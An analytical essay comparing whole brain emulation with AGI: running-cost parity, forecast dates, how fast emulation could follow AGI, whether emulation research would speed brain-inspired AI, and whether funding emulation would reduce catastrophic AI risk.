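The formula for an hour of an emulation's work can serve as one side of the condition:

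D/(P × N × H) + S/(N × H) + R/v ≤ T/W + r/q

The left side contains the costs of development, scanning and running, as before. On the right, T is the cost of developing and training the AI, and W is the number of hours of human work it replaces over its lifetime. One copy of the AI costs r per hour to run and does as much useful work in that hour as a person does in q hours.

The memo estimates that an instance of a frontier model needs 8–16 H100 chips, which rent for $16–32 an hour in total. Take the higher figure, and suppose that q = 1. Suppose also that a million copies of one emulated person work 20,000 hours each, that development costs $10 billion and the scan $4 billion, and that training an AI to do the same 20 billion hours of work costs $10 billion. Then

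$0.50 + $0.20 + $40,000 ≤ $0.50 + $32

which is false by a factor of more than 1,200. For the two sides to be equal, training the AI would have to cost about $800 trillion.

Cannell focuses on how the cost of imaging a brain compares with the cost of training an AI. That comparison would matter if the running costs were about equal. A $4 billion scan might then compete with a large training run, while a $100 billion scan would have to be spread over far more hours of work. At present, the difference in running costs is large enough to decide the outcome, whatever the scan costs.

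#### Cheaper chips don't close the gap

Falling chip prices would eventually make emulations cheaper than human workers, but not cheaper than AI, because halving the price of chips halves the cost of both an emulation and an AI instance. The memo compares the number of chips each needs. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250–2,500 instances of a frontier model. If models grow until each instance needs 100 chips, the same hardware could still run 200 instances.

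To close the gap, developers would have to run emulations on fewer chips. In the best case, a brain's work takes only 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is Carlsmith's estimate discussed earlier. An emulation that efficient would need about 15 chips, or possibly one if it could use the fast circuits that language models use. It would then cost about as much to run as an AI instance, or less. Cannell's condition therefore depends mostly on whether developers can compress an emulation about a thousandfold without losing the person's skills.

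If q is a tenth, meaning an AI instance does a tenth as much useful work per hour as a person, the AI's running cost rises to $160–320 for an hour's worth of human work, which is still far below $40,000. The emulation is cheaper only if q is below about 1/1,250, or 1/2,500 for a model that needs eight chips. In some jobs the AI may be that unproductive, or unable to do the work at all. But an employer can then hire a person for $200 an hour, so an emulation at today's estimated cost isn't the cheapest option in those jobs either.

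Forecasters don't expect the first emulation to be competitive either. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) has a related question on what an hour of the first emulation's experience will cost. In October 2025, the estimate was $7,620, with a range from $138 to $381,000. The central figure is less than a fifth of the memo's estimate but still 38 times the hourly cost of a senior professional.

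#### A memo for a few cents

The memo also compares what a language model and an emulated professional would cost to write 2,000 words. The model needs about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which cost between 3 and 9 cents at $10–30 per million. The emulated professional might need three hours, at a cost of $120,000. The memo concludes that the emulation costs about a million times more.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares two different things. A client who buys a three-hour memo from a senior lawyer pays for someone to read the documents, notice what is missing and take responsibility for the advice. The 3 cents covers only the words of one finished draft. It excludes the text the model has to read, any reasoning it writes before answering and any discarded drafts. If a human lawyer needs three hours to check and correct the result, that work alone costs $600. The emulation would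 then cost 200 times as much as the checked draft, which is the same as the ratio of its cost to a human lawyer's.

Counting chips has a similar problem. A thousand instances of a model aren't equivalent to a thousand lawyers, because they may all make the same mistake or fail at the same step. The memo's author acknowledges that the comparisons "are not all apples-to-apples". The comparison with a human wage is the fairest, because an accurate emulation does the same work as the person.

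The memo also argues that emulation requires AGI, so by the time anyone can buy an emulation, they can also buy an AGI at a reasonable price. This argument can't help settle which comes first, because it assumes that AGI does.

Even so, the gap is too large for these objections to close. An hour of emulation costs the same as 1.3–4 billion tokens from a language model, or roughly a billion words or more at the memo's rate of two words for every three tokens. An AI could read a great deal, write hundreds of drafts and check each of them several times, and still cost less than the emulation.

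Cannell also mentions people who would want an emulation in order to go on living. Parity may not matter to them, since they might pay for an emulation even if it never earned anything.

### Forecasts side by side

AGI forecasts depend heavily on how the forecaster defines AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute used a demanding definition, under which the AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

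| Source | What has to exist | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Unaided machines that outperform people at every task | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines able to take over every occupation completely | 10% chance by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Markets and models reviewed by Sarma and colleagues | AI that can do most economically valuable work | Mostly the 2030s |
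| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals at all desk work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, if all goes well |
| Sandberg | A human emulation, if feasible | 2064 |
| Metaculus | A full human emulation | 2073 |

The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to be able to do every task by 2047 but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, though the two milestones sound almost the same. To undercut the market for emulations, AI would need only to do most desk work cheaply, which is closer to the definition behind the forecasts for the 2030s. Emulation looks likely to come first if the 2116 date is used instead.

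Some people expect AGI before whole brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that many researchers expect AGI before 2050 or even 2030, while Hanson, the AI critic Gary Marcus and some others think it may take more than a century. The memo itself predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey also expected emulation to come later, partly because machine learning systems already exist. Forecasts should also allow for catastrophes, which have more time to stop a technology that takes longer to develop.

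Sandberg's model gives a rough idea of what these dates imply. The shares below are of all runs in the main version, including the 20% that never produce an emulation.

| If AGI arrives in | Runs in which emulation has already arrived |
| --- | --- |
| 2040 | 2% |
| 2053 | 20% |
| 2064 | 40% |
| 2080 | 60% |

In the model, emulation has almost no chance of being first if AGI arrives by 2040. This is consistent with the Metaculus forecast in October 2025, which put the chance that emulation would be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence at 1%. With the expert panel's median of 2050, emulation's chance in the model is nearly a fifth.

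This wrongly assumes that the two dates are independent. Better AI would speed up image tracing and much else, so if emulations came early, AGI would often have come even earlier.

### What could reverse the order?

**A long halt in AI** could let emulation come first, but a ban or an agreement between governments would have to last until emulation was ready, almost forty years on Sandberg's median. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, gave a 38% chance, about twice the share in Sandberg's model, though very few people had traded in it. A halt would also have to allow emulation research to continue. Researchers could keep using today's AI to trace neurons, but they wouldn't get the improved versions that some of the more optimistic forecasts rely on.

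**Far more money could speed up emulation.** The memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. At $30 million a year, it would take a thousand years to raise $30 billion, which is within Schons's rough cost range for a first human emulation. At $300 billion a year, it would take five weeks. The memo's author agrees that that much funding would bring emulation much closer, but doubts that anyone will provide it before AGI.

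Parity helps explain why, since private investors looking for cheap labour would do better to invest in AI. Funding for emulation would therefore probably have to come from governments, donors or people who hope to be copied. Even they couldn't immediately hire experienced staff, because the field is so small.

Language models might improve for a few more years and then stop short of doing most human work. Sarma and colleagues point out that emulation faces different obstacles, so a stall in deep learning need not slow it as much. Emulation also has clearer milestones, such as scan resolution or simulation speed, so people could see whether it was still advancing.

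A stall in AI progress seems the most favourable case for Hanson, because it requires no political agreement and leaves valuable jobs that only a human mind can do. Emulations would compete with people for those jobs, so their running cost would only have to fall to about $200 an hour, rather than the $16–32 an AI instance costs. On the memory-size trend, that would take about 17 years. But the stall would have to last until scanning and cell models were ready too, and the METR results up to 2026 don't look like the beginning of one.

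### How soon could emulation follow AGI?

AGI could do much of the remaining work on emulation, such as tracing neurons, writing simulation software and planning experiments. The memo's author thinks that even with superintelligent AI, emulation would take at least six months and could easily take more than a year.

Some of the delay comes from chemistry. In expansion microscopy, each of the brain's 1.2 million blocks takes four or five days to prepare, and most of that time is spent waiting for the gel to set or the chemicals to soak in. Preparing a whole brain takes at least several weeks, however many robots do the work.

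Adding microscopes is easier. Imaging a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years with the memo's hypothetical fast microscope, so 16,000 of them would finish in a year and 192,000 in a month. At $250,000 each, $10 billion, roughly the memo's assumed equipment budget, would buy 40,000 microscopes and complete the imaging in about five months. If each cost $50,000–100,000 to build, the same money would buy 100,000–200,000, and imaging would take one or two months. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so someone would first have to build the factories.

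Researchers also need the cell models. An AI could run fewer experiments by choosing better ones, but it would still have to wait one to three months for each batch of neurons to mature. Simulating a synapse on a computer avoids this delay, and better algorithms might greatly reduce the computation required. The memo's shortest estimate therefore assumes that researchers can do most of this work in simulation.

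Tests on mice have to come before the human scan, which nobody can repeat. The memo allows two months for one round of scanning, building and testing, and calls that optimistic. These steps mostly have to follow one another. An illustrative timetable might look like this:

| Step | Everything works first time | Some steps need repeating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grow neurons and find the cell models | 1 month | 6 months (two batches of 3 months) |
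| Test on mice | 2 months | 6 months (three rounds) |
| Prepare the human brain | 1 month | 1 month |
| Image it | 2 months | 5 months |
| Total | 6 months | 18 months |

A careful team might also test the method on monkeys, which would add time. The table also omits any long test of whether an emulation stays sane. To see whether it behaves normally through a year of its own experience, researchers would have to run it for a year at human speed, or for 2.4 months at five times human speed, which the memo treats as the likely maximum. A shorter test might miss slow changes in memory and personality.

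A cleverer scanning method could remove some of these steps. The memo's author doubts that even a superintelligence would find one, because any method has to extract petabytes of fine detail from the whole brain. The best optical methods for living tissue blur anything smaller than about a thousandth of a millimetre and reach only about a millimetre deep. The doubt is reasonable, though it is hard to be confident about what a superintelligence couldn't invent.

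Forecasters expect a much longer wait. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 people gave a 1.5% chance in December 2024, with estimates ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Some of them may think the science is harder than the memo suggests. But the memo estimates how fast emulation could follow if someone spent about $10 billion on equipment and put superintelligent AI to work on it, while the Metaculus question also depends on whether anyone would do so. Once AGI can do the work of emulations for less, the people most likely to pay for emulation are those who want to be copied themselves.

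## Does research on emulation speed up other kinds of AI?

AGI could help finish the work on emulation, but research on emulation might also help build AGI. Researners need a nearly complete scan and cell models that stay accurate for months to emulate a nurse, but they might need only one or two good ideas about how brains learn to build brain-inspired AI, and could use ordinary software for everything else. An emulation programme could therefore give AI developers those ideas long before it produced an emulation.

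### Linked technologies

According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom worried in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people who try to build emulations may get brain-inspired AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, he wrote that work on emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" first. Later it might produce a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and only after that a faithful copy.

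Bostrom thinks this is a bad way to reach AGI, because the builders could succeed without really understanding what they had built. He compares them to a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate's answers. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) draws a J-shaped curve of safety against likeness to the brain. At first, AI gets messier as it becomes more brain-like, so it is harder to give it the values its builders want. Safety rises again only near a full emulation, which would have compassion and other human safeguards. An emulation programme that stalls partway could leave the world with AI near the least safe point on the curve.

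The cost of emulation makes research on it more likely to help with other kinds of AI. Cheaper chips alone can't make an emulation competitive with an AI instance, so developers would also have to leave out details of the brain. In working out which details to omit, they would learn something about what intelligence requires. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a continuum between copying a brain in detail and borrowing its principles, and suggests that better understanding could reduce the computing an emulation needs.

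People who wanted emulation to come first have still advised against pushing for it. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at a 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, the vast majority of participants expected emulation to allow a safer start to AGI. Another workshop, held after the 2011 summit, considered whether to speed up emulation. The group's best guess was no, according to Salamon and Muehlhauser's 2012 report, which is quoted in the discussion thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*.

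The 2011 participants considered the alternative unsafe, and put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. Timing decided the matter, because pushing on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The report calls timing a "tiebreaker", which suggests that the other considerations were fairly evenly balanced, and it acknowledges many shortcomings in how the opinions were collected.

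One commenter on the report doubted that brain-inspired AI would come first, arguing that you can't learn how to build a mind just from a working model of a neuron, any more than from a transistor. Another replied that evolution has already arranged neurons into an intelligent system that engineers can imitate, and that some parts of the brain are simple enough to copy early.

### What each input gives to AI

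Cheaper computing helps every kind of AI. It also lets people build AI by brute force, with less understanding, which Bostrom considers a drawback. But an emulation programme would hardly affect the price of chips. A budget of $100 million would rent the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation for about 15 weeks, which is tiny by the AI industry's standards. Brain models also can't use the fast matrix circuits that language models rely on, so chips designed for emulation would help AI less than general progress in hardware.

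Better scanners are of little direct use to AI developers, who don't need expanding gels or stacks of microscopes. Any spillover would come from the scan data and would depend on what a wiring diagram shows about learning.

Cell models could help AI much more, because the missing rules for how synapses change over hours and days may contain much of the brain's learning algorithm. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, and AI developers would badly want these rules if they explained how.

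Eth hopes to favour emulation with nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record what happens inside the cells of a living brain. He thinks emulation probably needs them to succeed, while brain-inspired AI probably doesn't. Suppose brain-inspired AI would otherwise arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2053. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by four years and emulation by eight, emulation would arrive in 2045, a year before brain-inspired AI. AI built from scratch would still arrive before both if it was due in 2035, but emulation would come first if AI built from scratch was due in 2065.

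That only works if emulation and brain-inspired AI are already close together. It also assumes that the probes help emulation more than they help brain-inspired AI. This is doubtful, because the probes would let researchers watch synapses learn, which is probably the most useful information a builder of brain-inspired AI could get.

### Can researchers map the brain without learning how it learns?

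Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks better maps of the brain's connections would be good for AI safety. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he divides the brain into parts that mostly learn and parts that mostly don't. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, which he thinks include the ones behind human social instincts.

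Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives well before they understand the learning. If they understand the learning first, people will have algorithms capable of AGI and no idea how to make them compassionate. He says nearly all the neuroscientists with the most talent for AI study the learning parts, which he also considers easier to understand.

He argues that a connection map would mostly help with the drives. The wiring of an adult cortex is like the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. It contains what the brain has learned but gives only indirect clues about how the brain learned it. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and their wiring is much of what researchers need to know about them.

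Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, and say that mapping these structures could help people design better reward functions for AI. Their support isn't entirely independent, since Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay.

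Byrnes also hopes that if complete human brain maps were ready early, emulation might follow soon after brain-inspired AI. But he lists reasons it could still take years, such as the difficulty of translating memories into a form that suits computer chips. From what he had heard, he hoped for whole primate maps in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. That now looks too early, because the American programme described earlier aims only to have the infrastructure for a mouse map by 2033.

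A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum is much more pessimistic about emulation research as a whole. Its author would welcome a true emulation but thinks that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm. Some parts of the brain are much harder to copy than others, so researchers will be able to copy some long before they can copy them all. Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron could be useful to AI developers, who need something that works but, unlike an emulation team, don't need it to work the way a human does.

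The author considers several ways round this and rejects them:

- **Secrecy.** One closed project would have to do all the research without a leak, which the author thinks is barely practical for something so large.
- **Copying without understanding.** A team would still have to test models of small pieces of brain, and its tools would let others copy those pieces too.
- **Leaving out learning.** A model with only the fast electrical signals might be accurate for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, so it would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.
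- **Filling gaps with machine learning.** Some models of parts of the fly's brain already use training on behaviour or tasks to set missing values. Doing this for a human might make the model more capable without making it more human.

The essay's author isn't a neuroscientist and says these opinions are fairly new. The disagreement with Byrnes is also narrower than it looks. Both expect brain-inspired AI to come before emulation, both fear the early discovery of the brain's learning algorithm, and the author has some sympathy for Byrnes's view of connection maps. But Byrnes thinks researchers can make much better maps without learning much more about how the cortex learns, while the author expects any research that really brings emulation closer to make that knowledge easier to get as well.

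Byrnes seems to be right about wiring data on its own. Biologists have had the worm's wiring for forty years, and it hasn't led to a major advance in AI. But an emulation programme would also have to pay for cell models, which his argument doesn't cover. Modern scans can also record more than wiring. Fluorescent labels can show the proteins at a synapse, which may give clues about how that synapse changes.

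### How much sooner would AI arrive?

The memo behind the earlier cost estimates includes a calculation of how far $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward. Let T be the number of years until AGI, F the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, X the extra spending, and N what the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience. The extra money is a share X/(N × T) of all that spending before AGI, so

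time saved = T × F × X/(N × T) = F × X/N

The memo takes F as 3% and N as $1–2 billion, which makes X/N about 7%. The result is 0.0021 years, or 0.8 days. The memo's table labels this "per year of AI timeline", but T cancels out, so 0.8 days is the total effect of spending $100 million once. The label would be right for a programme that spent $100 million every year. Over ten years, that programme would spend $1 billion and bring AGI forward by about eight days.

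#### Neuroscience's share of AI progress

The 3% is a judgement based partly on a list of 20 major innovations in deep learning. The memo credits neuroscience with a strong influence on two of them, the original idea of a neural network (1958) and convolutional networks for images (1989). It finds a weak influence on five and none on the other 13, which include backpropagation, transformers and diffusion models. If a weak influence counts as half, neuroscience gets 23% of the credit over the whole period and 8% since 2011, close to the memo's own figures of 20% and 5%. The memo also calls neuroscience's contribution over the last five years negligible, but only one innovation on the list is that recent.

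The list may give neuroscience too much credit in some of the weak cases. Temporal-difference learning, a method for learning from delayed rewards, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found the matching dopamine signals nearly a decade later. But the list gives the idea of a neural network, which nearly everything else on it depends on, the same weight as a technique for stabilising training.

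The other evidence is spending. AI research and development costs $100–200 billion a year and the relevant neuroscience $2–4 billion, or about 2% as much. The memo's author argues that if neuroscience contributed a much larger share than that, AI companies would be foolish not to fund more of it. But companies tend to underfund basic research, partly because their rivals can read the results for free. If neuroscience's contribution is proportional to spending, N cancels out of the formula as well, and $100 million of either neuroscience or AI research saves about six hours.

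The essay offers a better objection to the historical evidence, which is that neuroscience has contributed little to AI because neuroscience hasn't got very far. If so, we can't tell from the past how much AI would gain from a programme that came close to succeeding.

#### The programme's share of neuroscience

The programme's 7% share depends on which spending counts as relevant, and a smaller total would make the share larger. The memo uses a total of $1–2 billion a year here and $2–4 billion in the spending comparison. Elsewhere it uses $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience, a figure from the 2025 report that Claude, which helped with the memo, thought was too low.

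The calculation also treats every dollar of relevant neuroscience as equally useful to AI. Byrnes would expect money for connection maps to help AI less than average, while the essay's author would expect money for cell models to help much more. The last row below shows the result if emulation research is ten times as useful per dollar.

| Assumption | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | Programme's share of a year's neuroscience | AGI arrives earlier by |
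| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memo's low case | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Memo's central case | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| Memo's high case | 10% | 10% | 4 days |
| Neuroscience gets only $0.5 billion a year | 3% | 20% | 2 days |
| Neuroscience matters as much as in AI's whole history | 20% | 7% | 5 days |
| Emulation research is ten times as useful | 3% | 70% (weighted) | 8 days |

No single change raises the result above about a week. Accepting the last three rows together would raise it to five months, so the small result depends heavily on several judgements all being roughly right.

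#### One large discovery

Neuroscience might produce nothing for years and then one enormous result, so an average describes it poorly. The memo's author considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience finds something AI is missing and brings AGI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10%. Combined with the 7% share, it makes the effect of $100 million about 2.6 days.

The 2.6 days is an average of a small chance that AI arrives five years sooner and a large chance of no effect. The money is 0.7% of a decade's funding for relevant neuroscience, so it has about a 0.14% chance, or one in 700, of producing the discovery. If emulation research were ten times as likely per dollar to produce it, the chance would be one in 70 and the average 26 days. A funder who thinks losing five years of safety research would be a disaster should consider the chance of that loss as well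 as the average.

### When AI is already advancing without neuroscience

AI built from scratch is now improving quickly with little help from brain research, which leaves less time for a discovery about the brain to matter. Suppose AGI would arrive in five years anyway and the discovery is equally likely at any moment before then. The discovery can't save more time than is left when it happens, which is two and a half years on average, so the expected time saved falls from 2.6 days to 1.3. The real figure would be even lower because developers would need time to turn a finding about synapses into a working system.

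The essay cites Flourish, a company whose researchers also hope to discover the brain's "core algorithm". It has reportedly raised $500 million, five times the budget in the calculation. This suggests that at least some investors think the industry spends too little on neuroscience, and that someone would quickly use the results of an emulation programme.

For now, AI seems to help neuroscience more than neuroscience helps AI, for example by tracing neurons. Better AI might also find general principles in brain data that people have missed, so emulation research could contribute more to other kinds of AI later. But the AI doing that analysis would already be very capable.

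The worry would grow again if progress in AI stalled. Byrnes expects language models to level off before they transform the world, and in *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he discussed why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. The measurements up to 2026 show little sign of a plateau. But if one came, companies with enormous budgets would look for what their systems lacked, and the brain would be an obvious place to look. A stall is also one of the few situations in which emulation could plausibly arrive before other kinds of AI, so emulation research would be most likely to speed up those other kinds when emulation had its best chance of coming first.

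## Should emulation be hastened for the sake of AI safety?

Anyone who funds emulation for the sake of AI safety accepts some risk of helping AI developers. They accept it because they hope that a copied human will be safer than any advanced mind engineers would otherwise build, and that it will arrive early enough to make a difference.

### What emulations might offer

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". An aligned system has goals that people can live with. A copy of a kind and honest person would start out kind and honest, whereas developers who build AI from scratch have to instil goals through training and struggle to check which goals the system has learned.

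We also know from long experience roughly what tempts people and how they behave under pressure, while a new kind of AI might surprise its makers in both respects. If developers scanned careful researchers, the copies could work on the safety of later AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that emulation is not a stable end state but may help people build safe AI.

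The memo that supplied the earlier cost estimates is skeptical of most of this. It questions whether a person would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's, and points out that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the essay on partial emulations discussed above, is more favorable to complete emulations, but also warns that an uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

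Like an AI, an emulation is software, so researchers could read every variable in it. But they would have trouble interpreting those variables, because neuroscientists still can't read a memory from a wiring diagram. With current knowledge, emulations would be easier to understand than AI mostly because we have experience of how people behave, and that experience is of people with bodies, friends and a normal lifespan.

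Accuracy is a bigger problem. The memo's author thinks uploading might produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane", because small errors in the cell models could change an emulation's personality. An emulated tax lawyer with a slightly altered personality might still be good at tax. But if people want to trust an emulation with decisions about AI *because* it has a particular person's motives, it has to be more accurate than it would for most jobs.

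Emulated researchers would also be very expensive. At $40,000 an hour, $100 million pays for 2,500 hours of one emulated researcher's time, or about 15 months of full-time work. The same money would pay for 250 years of full-time work by human researchers at $200 an hour. Until the running cost falls a long way, emulation adds safety researchers only if there are too few suitable humans to hire.

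One of two other proposals is to make an emulation gradually more intelligent until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. The memo replies that small chemical changes already affect personality, and that making someone much cleverer is a far larger change. The other proposal is to study an emulation as a specimen of human values. The memo answers that language models already contain a rich picture of those values, and that researchers can interview people, which doesn't require killing them. This answers the second proposal well but not the first, which is meant to produce a superintelligence that cares about human values, not just one that knows what they are.

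### What could go wrong with the emulations themselves

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and what policy could do about them. They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the research happens.

The main result supports hastening emulation. If emulation comes sooner, computers will be slower, so fewer emulations can run at first and society has more time to adjust. On the memory-size trend, for example, a group with $10 million of hardware could run seven copies if emulation arrived in 2048, or more than a thousand if it arrived 16 years later.

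They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More emulations could then start at once, which would presumably make it harder for copies of a few people to dominate.

A funder can't easily follow both suggestions with the same money. If cell models are the last input to be ready, paying for scans means more brains can be emulated when emulation arrives, but doesn't make it arrive sooner. Paying for cell models does, but those models are also what developers of brain-inspired AI would most like to have.

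Eckersley and Sandberg also worry about the theft of computing time. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if that time is easy to steal. An attacker who hijacked a large data centre could fill it with copies of a loyal engineer or soldier.

Eckersley and Sandberg's support for open research also depends on computer security. Publishing the methods makes emulation safer if the machines that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively expect security to be good enough, so they recommend open science and open-source software. At the 2023 workshop, Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI alignment, stressed keeping technical insights confidential. An open project would also give its results to AI developers, and good computer security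 would not prevent that.

These dangers add less to the total risk if AI built from scratch arrives first. Cheap artificial workers would already have upset labour markets and military balances, and a thief with stolen chips could do far more with AI than with emulations. The argument that "sooner is safer" therefore applies mainly if emulation is the first big change.

*Misuse and mistreatment.* An owner could edit a copy to make it more obedient, or secretly train it for work the original would have refused. People could also greatly harm the emulations. Foresight Institute lists failed uploads, breaches of privacy and mistreatment of conscious emulations among the concerns at its workshop. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports on a paper in which Sandberg sets out the ethical problems of emulating animal and human brains for research. A project racing to beat AI has less time to deal with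 these problems and more reason to run inadequately tested emulations.

### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Even a safe emulation wouldn't remove the danger from AI, because someone would probably still build AI from scratch later. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a world that develops emulation first has to survive two transitions, and Salamon means the same thing when she says that emulation is no stable resting point.

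Let r₂ be the chance of a catastrophe from AI if emulation doesn't come first. Let r₁ be the chance of a catastrophe from emulation, and r₂′ the chance of a later catastrophe from AI in a world that has come through the first transition. Emulation first is safer only if

r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂′ < r₂

which means that

r₂′ < (r₂ − r₁) / (1 − r₁)

If r₂ is 20% and r₁ is 5%, developing emulation first lowers the total risk only if r₂′ is below 15.8%. Emulation has to reduce the later danger from AI by about a fifth to make up for its own risk. The table shows the highest r₂′ at which developing emulation first does not raise the total risk.

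| Risk from emulation (r₁) | If r₂ is 20% | If r₂ is 50% | If r₂ is 86% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 19.2% | 49.5% | 85.9% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 47.4% | 85.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 84.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 41.2% | 83.5% |

The last column corresponds to the 2011 workshop, whose participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. At that level of pessimism, emulation needs to reduce the later risk only slightly to be worthwhile, even if it is quite dangerous itself. A 10% risk from emulation is hard to justify for someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well, because emulation would have to nearly halve the later risk.

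It isn't obvious that r₂′ would be lower. Emulated researchers could study AI safety, and governments might have learned from the first transition. But emulated engineers could also build more powerful AI sooner, and companies competing to use them might be unwilling to wait.

#### When the effort produces something else

The inequality assumes that a push for emulation produces an emulation. Suppose there is a chance q that it produces brain-inspired AI instead, with a risk of catastrophe r₃. The push then reduces risk only if

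q × r₃ + (1 − q) × [r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂′] < r₂

Suppose r₁ is 5%, r₂ is 20% and r₃ is 30%. If emulation would halve the later risk from AI to 10%, the emulation branch has a total risk of 14.5%, and the push is worthwhile if q is below 35%. If emulation would lower the later risk only to 15%, the total is 19.25%, and q has to be below 7%.

Most likely, though, a push would produce neither in time, and AI built from scratch would arrive first anyway. Let p be the chance that the push changes the order so that emulation comes first, and let q now be the chance that it changes the outcome to brain-inspired AI. Nothing changes in the remaining cases, so the condition becomes

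p × (reduction in risk from emulation first) > q × (increase in risk from brain-inspired AI)

With the more favourable figures above, emulation reduces the total risk by 5.5 percentage points and brain-inspired AI increases it by 10, so p must be at least 1.8 times q. A small q isn't enough to justify the push, because p may be even smaller. Forecasters on Metaculus gave emulation about a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. If a large programme doubled that, p would be 1%, and q would have to stay below 0.55%.

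For example, if q is the previous section's one-in-700 chance that $100 million of research leads to a major discovery for AI, the same $100 million would have to raise the chance of emulation coming first by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is conceivable if AGI is decades away, since $100 million is several years of current funding for emulation research. If AGI is five years away, it looks close to impossible, because laboratories couldn't hire and train the staff in time.

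### How much risk would $100 million remove?

The memo estimates the benefit directly. It argues that emulations would have no role if AI development continues, since AI would be ahead and far cheaper. It therefore considers the case most favourable to emulation, in which governments recognise the danger and halt AI development. Emulations then matter if they are ready before the halt collapses.

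Suppose that finishing the first emulation takes T months from the start of the halt, and that the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. If earlier spending makes the emulation ready Δ months sooner, it helps only when the halt collapses within those Δ months. The chance of that is approximately

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This chance is small when h is tiny, because the halt would have lasted anyway, and when h is large, because the halt collapses long before the emulation is ready. It peaks at Δ/(eT) when h = 1/T, which means the average halt lasts as long as the work takes.

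The memo takes T as 12 months, assuming that very capable AI is available to do the work. It estimates that $100 million spent beforehand would save about 0.3 months, because that AI would redo or improve on most of what people had achieved. These are the results for halts of different average lengths:

| Average length of the halt | Chance that arriving 0.3 months sooner matters |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.2% |
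| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 0.1% |

Since nobody can count on the ideal length, the author uses 0.3% and multiplies it by three further guesses:

- a 10% chance that emulations of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that isn't available more cheaply
- a 10% chance, if so, that the political situation permits a halt
- a reduction in catastrophic risk of 10 percentage points if the emulations are ready in time

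0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

Donors often measure such benefits in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Spending $100 million removes 0.03 basis points of risk, which is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. At that rate, removing one percentage point would cost about $330 billion.

The return per dollar falls as spending increases. The memo estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months and $1 billion only 0.5 months, or 1.5 and 0.05 basis points per billion dollars respectively. It suggests that the smaller grant could be worth making, but not the larger one.

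#### Changing the guesses

Multiplying the two 10% guesses gives a 1% chance of a world in which emulations are useful and governments have halted AI. There is little evidence for either guess, and an error in either changes the result proportionally.

| Chance of the favourable world | Basis points per billion, with the memo's 0.3% | With ideal timing (0.9%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
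| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 23 |

The last row is for an optimist who gives each of the two conditions a 50% chance. The benefit varies more than 700-fold across the table, so the estimate is best used to see what someone would have to believe to fund the work.

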